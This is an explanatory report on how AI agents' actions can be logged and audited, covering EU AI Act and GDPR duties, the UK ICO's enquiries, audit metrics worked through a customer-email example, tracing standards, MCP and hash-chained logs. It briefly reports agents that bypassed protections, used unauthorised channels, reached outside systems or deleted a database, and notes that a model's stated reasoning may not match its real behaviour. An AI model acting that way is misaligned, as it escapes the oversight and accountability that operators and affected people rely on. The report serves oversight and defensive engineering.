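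### Duties that have yet to begin

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. National Law Review identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Article 12*, on the non-profit website artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the same dates for the logging duty.

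Under Article 111, the duties generally apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although the Act sets a final deadline for systems meant for public authorities. A company could therefore launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 and argue that it has no duty to log. But agents change often, and a new model or set of tools might well count as a significant change in design. The company would therefore need records of its past configurations to show that it was still exempt.

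The European Commission had proposed the delay largely because technical standards were late. The standards matter because the articles are general. Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal.

The main international standard on logging is ISO/IEC 24970. National standards bodies voted on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. The draft describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for event logs. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, from an EU-funded catalogue of standards, now lists the standard as a final draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, refers to a 2026 edition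 and to a final draft of the European version. In January 2026, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version, which would leave companies about six months before the first duties begin.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have also been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Following a draft may be sensible engineering, but it creates no legal presumption of conformity until the EU cites the standard in the Official Journal.

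### An agent that screens applicants and an agent that books travel

An agent that reads job applications and ranks the candidates is high-risk under the Act, because Annex III covers AI intended to filter applications and evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, such as one that performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal characteristics, so a ranking agent would not qualify.

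From December 2027, an employer that uses the agent must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also:

- assign a competent overseer;
- follow the developer's instructions and monitor the agent;
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system.

An employer that has reason to think the agent presents a risk must suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay. None of these duties expressly requires a record of who reviewed each rejection or how long they spent on it. To show that the human review was real, an employer should record who the reviewer was, what they saw and anything they changed.

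An agent that books flights and hotels for the same company's staff and pays with a corporate card falls outside Annex III and is not a safety component, so Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 don't apply. The Act doesn't require the company to log any bookings, even if the agent spends €40,000 on the wrong flights. Tax and accounting rules will require the company to keep invoices, but an invoice doesn't record who gave the instruction or why the agent chose that flight.

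Many agents that can cause serious damage also fall outside the Act's high-risk categories. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database probably would, as would the agent that sent the private data. Annex III covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but it does not list the handling of private insurance claims. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers. Free and open-source systems are largely exempt too, unless someone markets them or puts them to use as high-risk systems.

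The law classifies a system by its intended purpose, so the same software can move from one category to the other. If a company's personnel department adapts a general office agent to rank job applicants, the company may have turned it into a high-risk system. Under Article 25, the company would then take on the developer's duties, including making sure that the system can log. A deployer can avoid this by deciding in advance which tasks an agent may perform and blocking the rest.

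### How data protection law limits a log

A complete log of the travel agent's activity would contain passport numbers, home addresses and the dates when employees are away. It might also reveal that someone needs a wheelchair or eats only halal food, and data protection law gives extra protection to information about health and religion. If an agent's query returns more customer data than the task needs, logging the full result creates a second copy of data the agent should never have read. The log of an agent that answers 500 customers a day would hold about 90,000 conversations after six months.

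The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to these records, and the UK has its own version. An organisation must have a specific purpose for collecting personal data and a legal basis for using it. It must collect only what that purpose requires, keep it no longer than necessary and protect it from unauthorised access. People can ask for a copy of their data and sometimes demand that the organisation delete it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to set a purpose for each stage of an agent's development and use, according to *ICO report agentic AI opportunities and risks* by the compliance company NAVEX. The law firm Wiggin reports that the ICO has also warned about agents that retain information "just because it might be useful in the future".

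From December 2027, the recruiter will be able to justify its log more easily than the travel department, because the AI Act will require the recruiter to keep one, and a legal obligation can be a basis for using personal data. The travel department will usually have to rely on its legitimate interests, such as detecting fraud or correcting bookings, and weigh them against the travellers' interests. Until December 2027, the recruiter is in much the same position, because the GDPR already limits its logs and the AI Act does not yet require any.

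Data protection law also creates a need for logs. Organisations must be able to show that they comply. They generally have 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. When the customer's data went out in the wrong email, the company needed to know quickly whose data it was and who had received it. Without a log of the agent's actions, the company would have kept less personal data but found it harder to help the people affected.

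Setting a retention period that serves both aims is difficult. The law firm Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* notes that the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, is concerned that errors can cascade through several decisions before anyone spots them. If an agent misreads an income figure in January and other agents rely on it until August, a log that covers only the last three months will show the consequences but not the cause. Where Article 26 applies, logs must be kept for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise. That exception leaves room for argument about particular data but is unlikely to justify deleting the whole log early.

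### Employees, secrets and theft

An agent's log also records the people who work with it. It can show when an employee started work, how they phrased their requests, and how often they rejected the agent's drafts. Under Article 26, an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system on them at work. That rule doesn't cover an employee if the travel agent only logs their instructions, but data protection and employment law still apply. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that the national courts had failed to protect the privacy of a man whose employer had read his workplace messages. Among other things, the courts had not properly examined whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring beforehand.

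An employer that collected logs to investigate failures would need a new justification to use them for performance reviews. If it used AI to analyse the logs and rate its reviewers, that second system could itself be high-risk, because Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers. Such ratings could also discourage reviewers from intervening, much as Sterz and colleagues feared burdensome reporting would.

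Some log contents are confidential for reasons unrelated to personal data. An agent that helps a legal department may copy advice into its log that the company could otherwise withhold from an opponent in court, and an agent that compares suppliers may record their unpublished prices. If an outside company hosts the log, that company's staff may be able to read all this. Passwords and access tokens are more dangerous to record, because a thief who obtained the log could use them to take actions as well as read information. A log that copied every file an agent opened would have stored a second copy of the token that PocketOS's agent misused.

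### What the UK regulator asked for in October

The ICO is now working out how agents should comply. Its January 2026 report did not try to prescribe detailed safeguards, according to *Agentic AI* (2026) on the law firm blog Data Protection Report. On 8 October the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence from developers, deployers and other experts. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that it also confirmed enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and accessed outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

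The ICO's call for evidence covers data security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness, purpose limitation and lawful processing. It creates no binding rules (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*), but the responses will inform guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making. The ICO takes such a code into account when it enforces the law.

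Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence, several about logs. Under data security, the ICO asked about structured logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions and are tamper-evident, meaning later changes can be detected. Under transparency, it asked about summaries and audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. It also asked how logging helps when an automated decision passes through several stages, and what developers should tell deployers so that each knows its legal role.

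These requests suggest that the ICO regards a good log as part of data protection, even though the log itself stores personal data. They don't specify how much of a conversation a company may keep. The ICO concedes that many of the problems require organisational and technical measures as well as policy. The call closed on 20 November, so for some time companies will have to choose those measures without the promised guidance.

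### Ways to keep less, and what each one loses

The simplest measure is to record selectively. A company might log every tool call, approval and permission check but leave out the text that the agent read and wrote. In the email case, investigators would see that the agent queried the customer database and then sent a message. They would not see the private data in the message, though they might recover it if the mail server still had a copy. Recording full text only for consequential actions is a reasonable compromise, but someone has to predict which actions will matter, and the over-broad query might have looked routine at the time.

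Redaction removes sensitive details from a log and keeps the rest of the text. If the software replaces every name with the same blank, investigators can't tell whether the agent sent a customer their own data or someone else's. Replacing each name with a consistent label, such as "Customer A" or "Customer B", lets them see that mistake. The company then needs a separate, well-protected key to identify the customers, and the log remains personal data while the company holds that key. Automatic redaction can also miss an unusual name, or remove an invoice number that was the only link to a disputed payment.

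A company can instead keep the full record and restrict who sees which part. The overseer might see the action and its recipient, while an investigator could open the text only with a second person's approval. Restricting access by role preserves all the stored evidence, but it may hide a problem from the person best placed to notice it. An overseer who can see only that an email went to a customer can't spot another customer's address in the email. The complete record still exists, so a thief, a court order or a careless administrator could expose it.

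The most private option is to store only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a record that changes if the record changes. If the customer produces the email, the company can recalculate its fingerprint and check that it matches the one stored when the email was sent. If nobody has kept the email, the company can't use the fingerprint to recover what the agent wrote. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because a missing comma and a rewritten paragraph both produce a different code.

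Fingerprints of short, predictable data offer little privacy. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer can calculate the fingerprint of each one almost instantly and see which matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but if the company loses the key, it can no longer use the fingerprints to verify anything. European data protection authorities have therefore treated fingerprinting as a way to disguise personal data rather than make it anonymous.

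For the travel agent, a combination would probably work best. The company could keep the full text for a few weeks, encrypted and open to few people, then delete it and keep the list of actions, the approvals and the fingerprints for longer. How long it keeps the full text should depend on how long travellers usually take to notice a mistake. If someone complains about a task, the company would have to stop the deletion for that task, so staff would need to be able to find its trace quickly.

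The recruiter has less freedom, because once Article 26 applies, it must keep the logs that the system automatically generates. Removing their contents after a few weeks could breach that duty. The developer therefore has to make most of the privacy choices earlier, when it decides what the agent will log.

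## What must a log contain to show what happened and who was responsible?

When a developer chooses what an agent will log, it also determines which questions anyone can answer about that agent later. Nian and colleagues start from the finding that an investigator would need to make and work back to the log. A defensible finding covers what the action was, the context in which it occurred, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from later changes. Each part requires something different of the log:

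- Recoverable actions: the log contains the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them.
- Coverage of the whole run: it shows every stage of the task, including failed attempts, retries and approvals.
- Checkable policies: it contains the facts needed to decide whether the agent followed the rules.
- Attributable responsibility: it links each action back to whoever set it in motion.
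- Trustworthy evidence: nobody can alter it unnoticed, which matters for the other four because a complete log proves little if someone could have rewritten it.

Nian and colleagues do not formally prove that five conditions are enough, but they explain why they add no others. Delay in discovering a violation, for example, is already covered by the condition that policies be checkable. They leave out privacy because it limits what a company may record rather than making a record useful to an investigator.

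### A log of the customer email

In a fuller version of the customer-email example, the agent first tries to send a different email, and a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a human approves the second attempt. The log below adds invented details. The company uses two agents, a service agent that writes to customers and a records agent that looks up information for it. Customer A has asked about a late parcel.

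| Entry | Time | Called by | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:00 | – | Employee | Asks the service agent to reply to customer A |
| 2 | 10:02:04 | 1 | Service agent | Asks the records agent for A's order |
| 3 | 10:02:06 | 2 | Records agent | Searches the database for all orders from A's street and receives the records of A and B |
| 4 | 10:02:09 | 1 | Service agent | Asks the courier's system about the parcel and learns that it is at a depot |
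| 5 | 10:02:15 | 1 | Service agent | Requests to send draft 1 to A |
| 6 | 10:02:15 | 5 | Policy check | Blocks draft 1 because it contains a card number |
| 7 | 10:02:21 | 1 | Service agent | Requests to send draft 2 to A, as a retry of entry 5 |
| 8 | 10:02:21 | 7 | Policy check | Finds no card number and holds draft 2 for approval |
| 9 | 10:04:40 | 8 | Reviewer | Approves draft 2 |
| 10 | 10:04:41 | 7 | Mail server | Sends draft 2 to A |

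The log also stores the text of both drafts and each agent's configuration. Draft 2 contains customer B's home address. The records agent retrieved the address by searching the whole street, the service agent copied it into the email, and the reviewer approved the email.

Suppose the company had kept a less detailed log of the same run. This log includes only the attempts that went through, so entries 5 and 6 are missing. For the database search and the courier request, it includes the name of the tool and the time but not the query or the answer. It also doesn't record which agent called the records agent.

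### Did the log capture the actions?

A log doesn't have to capture everything that happens inside the model. Nian and colleagues are concerned with "policy-relevant" actions, such as tool calls, database queries, file operations, approvals and handoffs between agents. The company decides which actions are relevant. Here it counts all ten, so the thinner log scores as follows:

action coverage rate = relevant actions in the log ÷ all relevant actions = 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8

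To calculate this, the company has to know what actually happened, for instance from a test run it watched by other means, because a log doesn't show how many actions it missed.

An action can appear in a log without enough detail to be useful. Record fidelity measures this by taking the fields needed to reconstruct each recorded action, finding the share of them that survive, and averaging those shares. Suppose each tool call needs four fields: the tool, the time, the query and the result. The thinner log keeps two of the four for the database search and two of the four for the courier request. It keeps everything for the other six actions:

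record fidelity = (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 8 = 0.875

The average looks respectable even though the missing details include the search that exposed customer B's address. It gives every action equal weight, so a company should also set a separate minimum for actions that could do serious harm.

### Did it cover the whole run?

Coverage of the run depends on phases, which are stretches of consecutive steps of the same kind. The email task has six: the request (entry 1), gathering information (2 to 4), the first attempt (5 and 6), the retry (7 and 8), the approval (9) and the sending (10). A phase counts as covered if the log shows both that it happened and what kind of phase it was. The thinner log has lost the first attempt:

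lifecycle phase coverage = phases covered ÷ all phases = 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83

A companion measure, the gap burden, adds up the size of the missing phases, which here is two steps. The two measures together are more informative than either alone, because another log could also have five of six phases but lack a phase of a thousand steps. The company can count the gap in time instead of steps, but this gap would then be easy to overlook, since it lasts only six seconds in a task of nearly three minutes.

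Anyone judging the reviewer needs those six seconds, because they show that draft 2 was the second attempt of an agent that had just tried to send a card number. An investigator who knew this would want to find out whether the reviewer's screen mentioned it. Without those six seconds, draft 2 looks like an ordinary email that someone approved. If entry 7 had also lost its label as a retry, nobody could recognise that phase either, so coverage would fall to four phases out of six and the gap burden would rise to four steps.

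Nian and colleagues leave a weakness in phase coverage unresolved. A log with no approval phase could mean that nobody approved the action or that the software failed to record the approval. They suggest that software may need to mark explicitly when each phase begins and ends.

### Which rules can the log settle?

A structural policy is a rule that a machine can check against a log. Suppose the company has four:

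1. A human must approve every email to a customer before it leaves.
2. An agent may read only the records of the customer named in the request.
3. Every outgoing email must pass the check for card numbers.
4. Agents may use only the outside services on the company's list.

A program that checks a rule against a log can return "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". The full log settles all four. The agents broke the second rule at entry 3 and complied with the others. The thinner log doesn't contain the search or its result, so the second rule becomes undecidable:

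structural policy decidability rate = policies that the log can settle ÷ all policies = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

If only the approval field is removed from the full log, entry 9 still records that the review of draft 2 closed at 10:04:40, but not who decided or what they decided. All ten actions remain in the log, so the action coverage rate is still 1. However, the log no longer shows whether the first rule was followed. The email was held for 2 minutes and 19 seconds and then sent. The reviewer may have approved it, or the hold may have expired and the software may have released the email automatically. The accountable manager could not tell customer B which of these happened.

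Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable if any field needed to decide it is missing from every log entry that could help decide it. Those entries must together contain all the needed fields, and combining them cannot supply a field that none of them contains. For example, if no entry records the approval decision, logging more emails in the same format would not supply it.

They concede that this result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from how they define "decidable". The definition is also somewhat too strict for rules with several parts. Suppose the company required approval and also forbade emails after 6 p.m. An email sent at midnight would break the combined rule whether or not anyone had approved it. A sensible checking program would report the violation, but the definition makes the rule undecidable because the approval field is missing.

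The proposition shows that a policy is undecidable if a field is missing everywhere, but the policy may still be undecidable if the field appears only in some places. The field has to be present for each action that the policy covers. For example, a record of the approval for Monday's email does not show whether anyone approved Tuesday's.

A company should therefore write its rules before it chooses a log format, then list the fields that each rule needs. Adding an approval field beforehand is usually easy. If the field was never recorded, an investigator has to look for evidence of approval elsewhere, such as in the reviewer's messages, and may not find it.

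Like other averages, the decidability rate can be the same for logs with different gaps. The log without the second rule's evidence and the log without the approval field both score 0.75, though they leave different people unable to explain themselves. A company could also raise its score by adding trivial rules that can be decided from any log. It would learn more from a list of the undecidable rules than from the rate.

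None of the four rules covers customer B's complaint that the company disclosed private data. Nian and colleagues restrict their measures to structural policies because a machine can't yet reliably tell from these records alone whether an agent broke a rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify a customer", which they list as an open problem. The second rule helps because it catches the search that made the disclosure possible. But a search limited to customer A could still return a note that mentions B, and the email could then disclose B's address without breaking any of the four rules, so a person would have to read the email to check.

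They also measure audit detection latency, the time between a violation and the earliest moment it can be established from the log. If the entries reach the company's central store immediately, the breach of the second rule can be established within seconds of 10:02:06. If the software uploads them at two the next morning, the delay is almost 16 hours. Both figures assume that a person or program is checking the log.

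### Who was responsible?

The delegation chain is the path of authority behind an action. For the database search, it runs from the records agent back through the service agent to the employee. In the full log, an investigator can trace it by following the "called by" column from entry 3 to entry 2 to entry 1. The thinner log doesn't record who called the records agent, so its chain stops there. An investigator might guess the rest from the times, but the guess could be wrong if the records agent was serving 20 other agents in the same second.

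Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions whose whole chain can be recovered. In the thinner log, the database search has a broken chain and the two unrecorded actions have none:

attribution completeness = actions with a full chain ÷ all relevant actions = 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7

A related measure is the average number of links recovered. A chain missing its last link may still help an engineer find out which agent ran the search, but the last link often connects the chain to a human.

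Tracing the chain of calls back from the sent email leads through the service agent to the employee but misses the reviewer, because the reviewer did not call the mail server. The log therefore needs a separate link between the approval and the exact text approved. Otherwise, a reviewer who approved one version could be blamed for another.

The chain also shows who called whom, but not which information each step relied on. The service agent's request at entry 7 traces back to the employee's request, but the address in the draft came from the search at entry 3. To establish this, someone would have to compare the draft with the search result, or the software would have to label where each piece of data came from. Nian and colleagues note that when several components jointly produce an outcome, responsibility forms a network rather than a single line. Here the network would include both agents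 and the reviewer.

This may not identify the accountable person. The chain ends with the employee who asked for the reply, and the manager who is accountable for the service agent may be named only in a register of agents like the one IMDA recommends.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if every main score reaches a minimum chosen for the deployment and the gap burden stays below a maximum. They give no evidence for where to set these limits. Lower scores could be acceptable for an agent that drafts meeting notes than for one that pays suppliers. A company that accepts 95% coverage of payments may be unable to explain one payment in twenty.

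### Linking entries across agents and companies

The table above combines records from at least five systems: the two agents, the database, the policy check and the mail server. Each writes its own log, often in its own format. Their entries can be combined only if every system attaches the same identifier to its entries for the task. *Trace Context*, from the web standards body W3C, gives a common format for passing on such an identifier.

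When the service agent starts the task, its software generates a trace identifier, a long random number, and gives each operation its own number. When the service agent calls the records agent, it sends the trace identifier and the calling operation's number. The records agent copies the trace identifier into its own entries and stores the calling operation's number as the "parent". A program can later collect every entry with the same trace identifier and link each one to its parent to form a tree. The "called by" column in the table is a simplified version of this.

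Both agents must contribute to the log. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, recommends that the calling agent record the handoff and the called agent record its own steps under its own name. In the example, the service agent would write entry 2 and the records agent would write entry 3. If both used the same name, one agent would appear to have done everything.

Log entries that share identifiers can still record different information. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting records from software, is developing shared field names for AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes spans, which are records of single timed operations, and includes fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, the model requested and the model that responded. Most of these fields are required only if the information is available.

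The agent's standing instructions and the messages it exchanges with the model are "opt-in", so the software leaves them out of the log unless someone turns them on. This is a reasonable default for privacy, but a company that never changes it will have no record of those messages, and may lose the text of draft 2 with them. The fields for calling an agent mostly cover identity, models and usage, so the company should check that its software records approvals and add a field if it doesn't.

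The conventions are still marked as in development, and some field names have already changed. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, one release replaced the field that identified the AI system with a new field, under a different name, for its provider. A program that looks only for the new name would miss the information in older logs, and it would seem impossible to tell whether a rule that depends on that information was followed. Companies that keep logs for years need to record which version of the conventions each log follows.

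Tracing becomes harder when a task leaves the company. At entry 4, the service agent contacts a courier. The agent can send the trace identifier with its request, but the courier may ignore the identifier, start a new trace or delete its records after a week. Nian and colleagues consider how parties that each hold part of the trace could reach a joint finding, without giving all their records to one of them, to be an open problem.

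### Proving who delegated the task

A trace identifier shows which log entries belong together, but not whether anyone had authority to start the task. *0033 Observability*, a proposal from the Kubernetes community project Kube Agentic Networking, would send the identifier of the user who delegated authority along with the trace. This would help an investigator, but any system that passes on an ordinary text field can change it, so a faulty or compromised agent could name the wrong user.

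A digital signature offers stronger evidence. Typically, the employee logs in and authorises the service agent to act. The company's identity system then issues a token, a small file that names the employee and the agent, lists what the agent may do and gives an expiry time. The identity system signs the token with a secret key, and the database can use the matching public key to check who issued the token and that nobody has changed it since. If the database logs the token's identifier with the query, investigators can connect the query to the employee's authorisation.

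Tobin South and colleagues proposed this kind of delegation for AI agents in a 2025 position paper. Nian and colleagues summarise the proposal as combining signed tokens with machine-readable permissions. Similar systems already let people use an account with one company to log in to another's website. In the Singapore Consensus, a 2026 report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues see growing agreement that an agent should prove both its own identity and whose authority it is using, rather than simply act as if it were the user.

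A token can also block actions, as Terminal 3's payroll credential can. A token limited to customer A's records would have let the database reject the search of the whole street, but only if the database could enforce such a narrow limit. Many companies instead grant access to a whole table because that is easier to manage.

Nian and colleagues point out that signed delegation covers the moment of authorisation and not the rest of the run. A valid token would show that the service agent was authorised to email customer A, but not what the email contained or whether the agent had retried after a block. Their own tool, Aegis, checks tool calls before they run and records their arguments, results and approvals, but it captures only the immediate caller and the session, not the full delegation chain. A company would need to connect Aegis's records to the signed delegation tokens.

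According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites so that a site can distinguish it from an impostor. The signature establishes which agent made the request, but does not by itself show which user gave the instruction or what they allowed.

### What the Model Context Protocol leaves out

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP software kits. With MCP, a developer can connect an agent to a customer database and a mail server without writing a separate connector for each pairing of agent and tool.

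In September 2026 the privacy association IAPP published *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, an article about the Model Context Protocol (MCP) by the software engineer Kapil Duraphe. Duraphe welcomes a new feature that lets a company decide centrally which agents may reach which systems, but warns that MCP has no built-in standards for tracing and logging. A company may therefore discover only during an incident that it can't find out what an agent did or who authorised it.

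The current specification handles tracing better than this suggests. The changelog for the July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) documents where to put trace identifiers in a request and what to call them. If everyone follows these conventions, a trace can start in the user's application, continue through the MCP server (the program that offers a tool to the agent) and include whatever that server calls next. The project explained in May that the whole sequence can then appear as a single tree.

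But a company can follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP) without producing such a trace. The project's official proposal specifies the names to use "when" software passes on a trace, but does not require software to pass one on. For example, a change that Kludex (2026) submitted to MCP's Python toolkit adds tracing to both ends of a request, but records nothing until the user sets up an OpenTelemetry package to collect the data.

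Duraphe's point about logging is better supported. MCP has a feature called Logging that lets a server send log messages to the agent's software. The July release deprecated it, so it still works, but new products should not adopt it, and the project may remove it after at least a year. The changelog recommends OpenTelemetry or a program's ordinary error output instead. This is a smaller loss for accountability than it sounds, because the feature carried whatever messages a server sent and was never a standard record of who approved an action.

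The same release removed sessions, which had linked related requests to a server through a shared identifier. A company that used this identifier to group an agent's actions now needs trace identifiers or its own labels. The new specification recommends that client software identify itself on every request. This makes each log entry more informative, but the software supplies its own name, and the name does not identify the employee behind the request.

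The Model Context Protocol's March 2026 roadmap listed audit trails among the difficulties that large companies were having, and the maintainers expected to address most such needs through optional extensions. The August roadmap describes progress mainly on authorisation and lists agent identity and delegation to sub-agents as a priority, but it doesn't mention audit trails.

There is a reasonable case for leaving logs out of the protocol, since a small tool on one person's laptop doesn't need the records that a bank needs, and OpenTelemetry already exists. But MCP support isn't evidence that a product keeps an adequate log, so before buying it, the deployer should run a task like the email example and try to reconstruct it from the records.

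### Who has to build the log?

In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues divide this work by role. They expect an agent's developer to build a logging system that captures inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They also expect the developer to let users inspect what the agent did on their behalf.

The deployer adapts the logging to its own circumstances, protects the logs from tampering, and uses them for monitoring and alerts. When several agents work together, whoever operates the software that distributes work among them (the orchestration layer) has to keep the agents' records consistent. These recommendations have no legal force, though the contributors include people from leading AI companies and government safety institutes.

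The division is sensible, but the undecidability result reveals a problem with it. A deployer knows that its emails need approval, while the developer decides which fields the software can record. If the developer omitted the approval decision, the deployer may have no setting that adds it, and would have to build its own approval step outside the agent and log the decision there. It is better for the deployer to give the developer a list of its rules before signing the contract.

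Responsibility is also unclear when agents from two companies interact. In the email example, the deployer operates the software that connects its two agents, so it must keep their records consistent. Nobody operates such software across both the deployer and the courier, so their contract would have to make one of them responsible for keeping the records consistent.

Unlike Nian and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues want developers to record "reasoning traces", including how the agent divided up the goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it found influenced its decisions. In the email example, a trace might show that the records agent searched the whole street because it could not find customer A's house number, which would help an engineer keep this from happening again. But the trace is weaker evidence than the database query, because a model can produce a plausible explanation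 that does not match what determined its output.

### How common are these gaps?

To find out how far existing agents fall short, Nian and colleagues used Agent Audit, their own tool for examining code without running it. They report results for six well-known open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Agent Audit produced 617 security findings and classified 269 of them as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. Such a tool might run a command just because the model's output contained it.

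These findings are only indirect evidence about logs, because a tool could accept dangerous input and still record every command in full, or be secure and record nothing. Nian and colleagues argue that security is a prerequisite, because a system with unchecked inputs can't produce trustworthy records. Their argument is persuasive if an attacker could use the flaw to alter or bypass the log. It is less persuasive if the flawed tool has no access to the log, especially if separate software does the recording.

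The total of 617 findings may also overstate the number of real defects. Only 134 of them, about a fifth, were in the tool's highest confidence category. A later version of Agent Audit scanned OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and automatically classified 615 of its 680 findings as probable false alarms. Most of those arose because OpenClaw is designed to trust its extensions, so the six projects may not have the same rate of false alarms.

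The choice of projects also limits the result. Several of the six are research software, including a benchmark for machine-learning experiments and a simulation of characters in a small town. Their creators had little reason to record who approved a payment. Nian and colleagues did not examine commercial products, and the companies that make them may keep better internal records.

Their review of earlier research addresses the question somewhat more directly. They compared safety tests, monitoring tools, audit frameworks and accountability proposals with the five conditions, and found none that covered all five. The most neglected conditions were coverage of the whole run and protection of the evidence. This finding also rests on their own reading of what each paper describes, and some of the papers had other aims.

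A direct test would be to give deployed agents a task with a known violation and ask an independent auditor to work out from the logs what happened, which rule the agent broke and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues have not yet run this test on any system, and they acknowledge that it would take considerable work.

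## How can anyone tell that the log is complete and true?

An auditor who relies on a log has to know that nobody changed it afterwards and that nothing is missing. Suppose the manager in the email case produces a log in which a reviewer approves draft 2. Customer B's lawyer could reply that the company wrote the log and had a month to edit it. Nian and colleagues reviewed earlier approaches and found only two that offered any cryptographic or similar protection against such changes.

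### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3:

- None (level 0): people with access can change an entry, and nothing will reveal it.
- Append-only (level 1): the system accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones. No cryptography ties the entries together.
- Hash-chained (level 2): each entry carries a code that depends on the entry before it, so a change to one entry breaks the links that follow.
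- Signed (level 3): the system signs entries, or batches of them, with a secret key, so outsiders can check them without relying on the system itself.

An ordinary database table is at level 0. Append-only storage is better, but it depends on the software that enforces the append-only rule. An administrator who can turn that rule off or edit the underlying file may be able to change the log without leaving a trace.

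A company can't protect a log against tampering retroactively. If it signs last year's log today, the signature can reveal changes made after the signing, but not any made before it.

The scale ranks methods but doesn't account for who holds the signing key. If the key is on the same server as the log, an administrator can rewrite an entry and sign the new version, which will then pass an outsider's check. A hash-chained log could be better evidence than a signed one if somebody outside the company keeps a copy of its hashes.

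### A hash chain worked by hand

A hash function turns any text into a short code, the same kind of fingerprint that a company can keep after it deletes an email. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry also includes the code of the previous entry. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula for one such chain, slightly simplified here:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ is its code, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The software has to write every entry in a fixed format, because even an extra space would produce a different code.

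SHA-256 takes too much work to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy function. Each entry is a single word. The function adds up the positions of the word's letters in the alphabet (A is 1, Z is 26), adds three times the previous code, and keeps the last two digits as the new code. The starting code is 10.

Suppose the reviewer in the email case never answered, so the hold on draft 2 ran out and the software released the email automatically. The log would then contain:

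| Entry | Text | Sum of letters | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HELD | 29 | 3 × 10 + 29 = 59 | 59 |
| 2 | EXPIRED | 81 | 3 × 59 + 81 = 258 | 58 |
| 3 | SENT | 58 | 3 × 58 + 58 = 232 | 32 |

Someone at the company later changes EXPIRED to APPROVED, so that a human seems to have agreed. The letters of the new word add up to 97, and 3 × 59 + 97 = 274, which gives the code 74. The log still holds 58, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice the mismatch.

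The person could change the second entry's code from 58 to 74. The third entry would then fail the check, because 3 × 74 + 58 = 280, which gives 80, and the log has 32. If they changed that code to 80 as well, the three entries would agree again. But the last code would now be 80, so anyone who wrote down 32 when the email went out would know that somebody had altered the log, though not which entry.

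The toy function is easy to cheat, since it has only 100 possible codes and many words share the same sum. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that have the same code.

### What a valid chain can hide

A chain reveals a deleted entry only if a later entry remains, because the later entry's code depends on the deleted one. If someone deletes the third entry from the original log, the other two still pass every check, and the email appears never to have been sent.

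A crash can remove entries from a log, just as deliberate deletion can. Shaw tested a system that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may go ahead and writes the decision into a hash chain. In one configuration, the database reported a decision as saved before it had reached the disk. Shaw crashed this database in five runs. Each run lost at least one decision that a client had already received, seven in total, yet all five chains still passed verification. In Shaw's illustration, an agent issues a $450 refund just before such a crash, and the customer receives the money but the record of who authorised it is lost.

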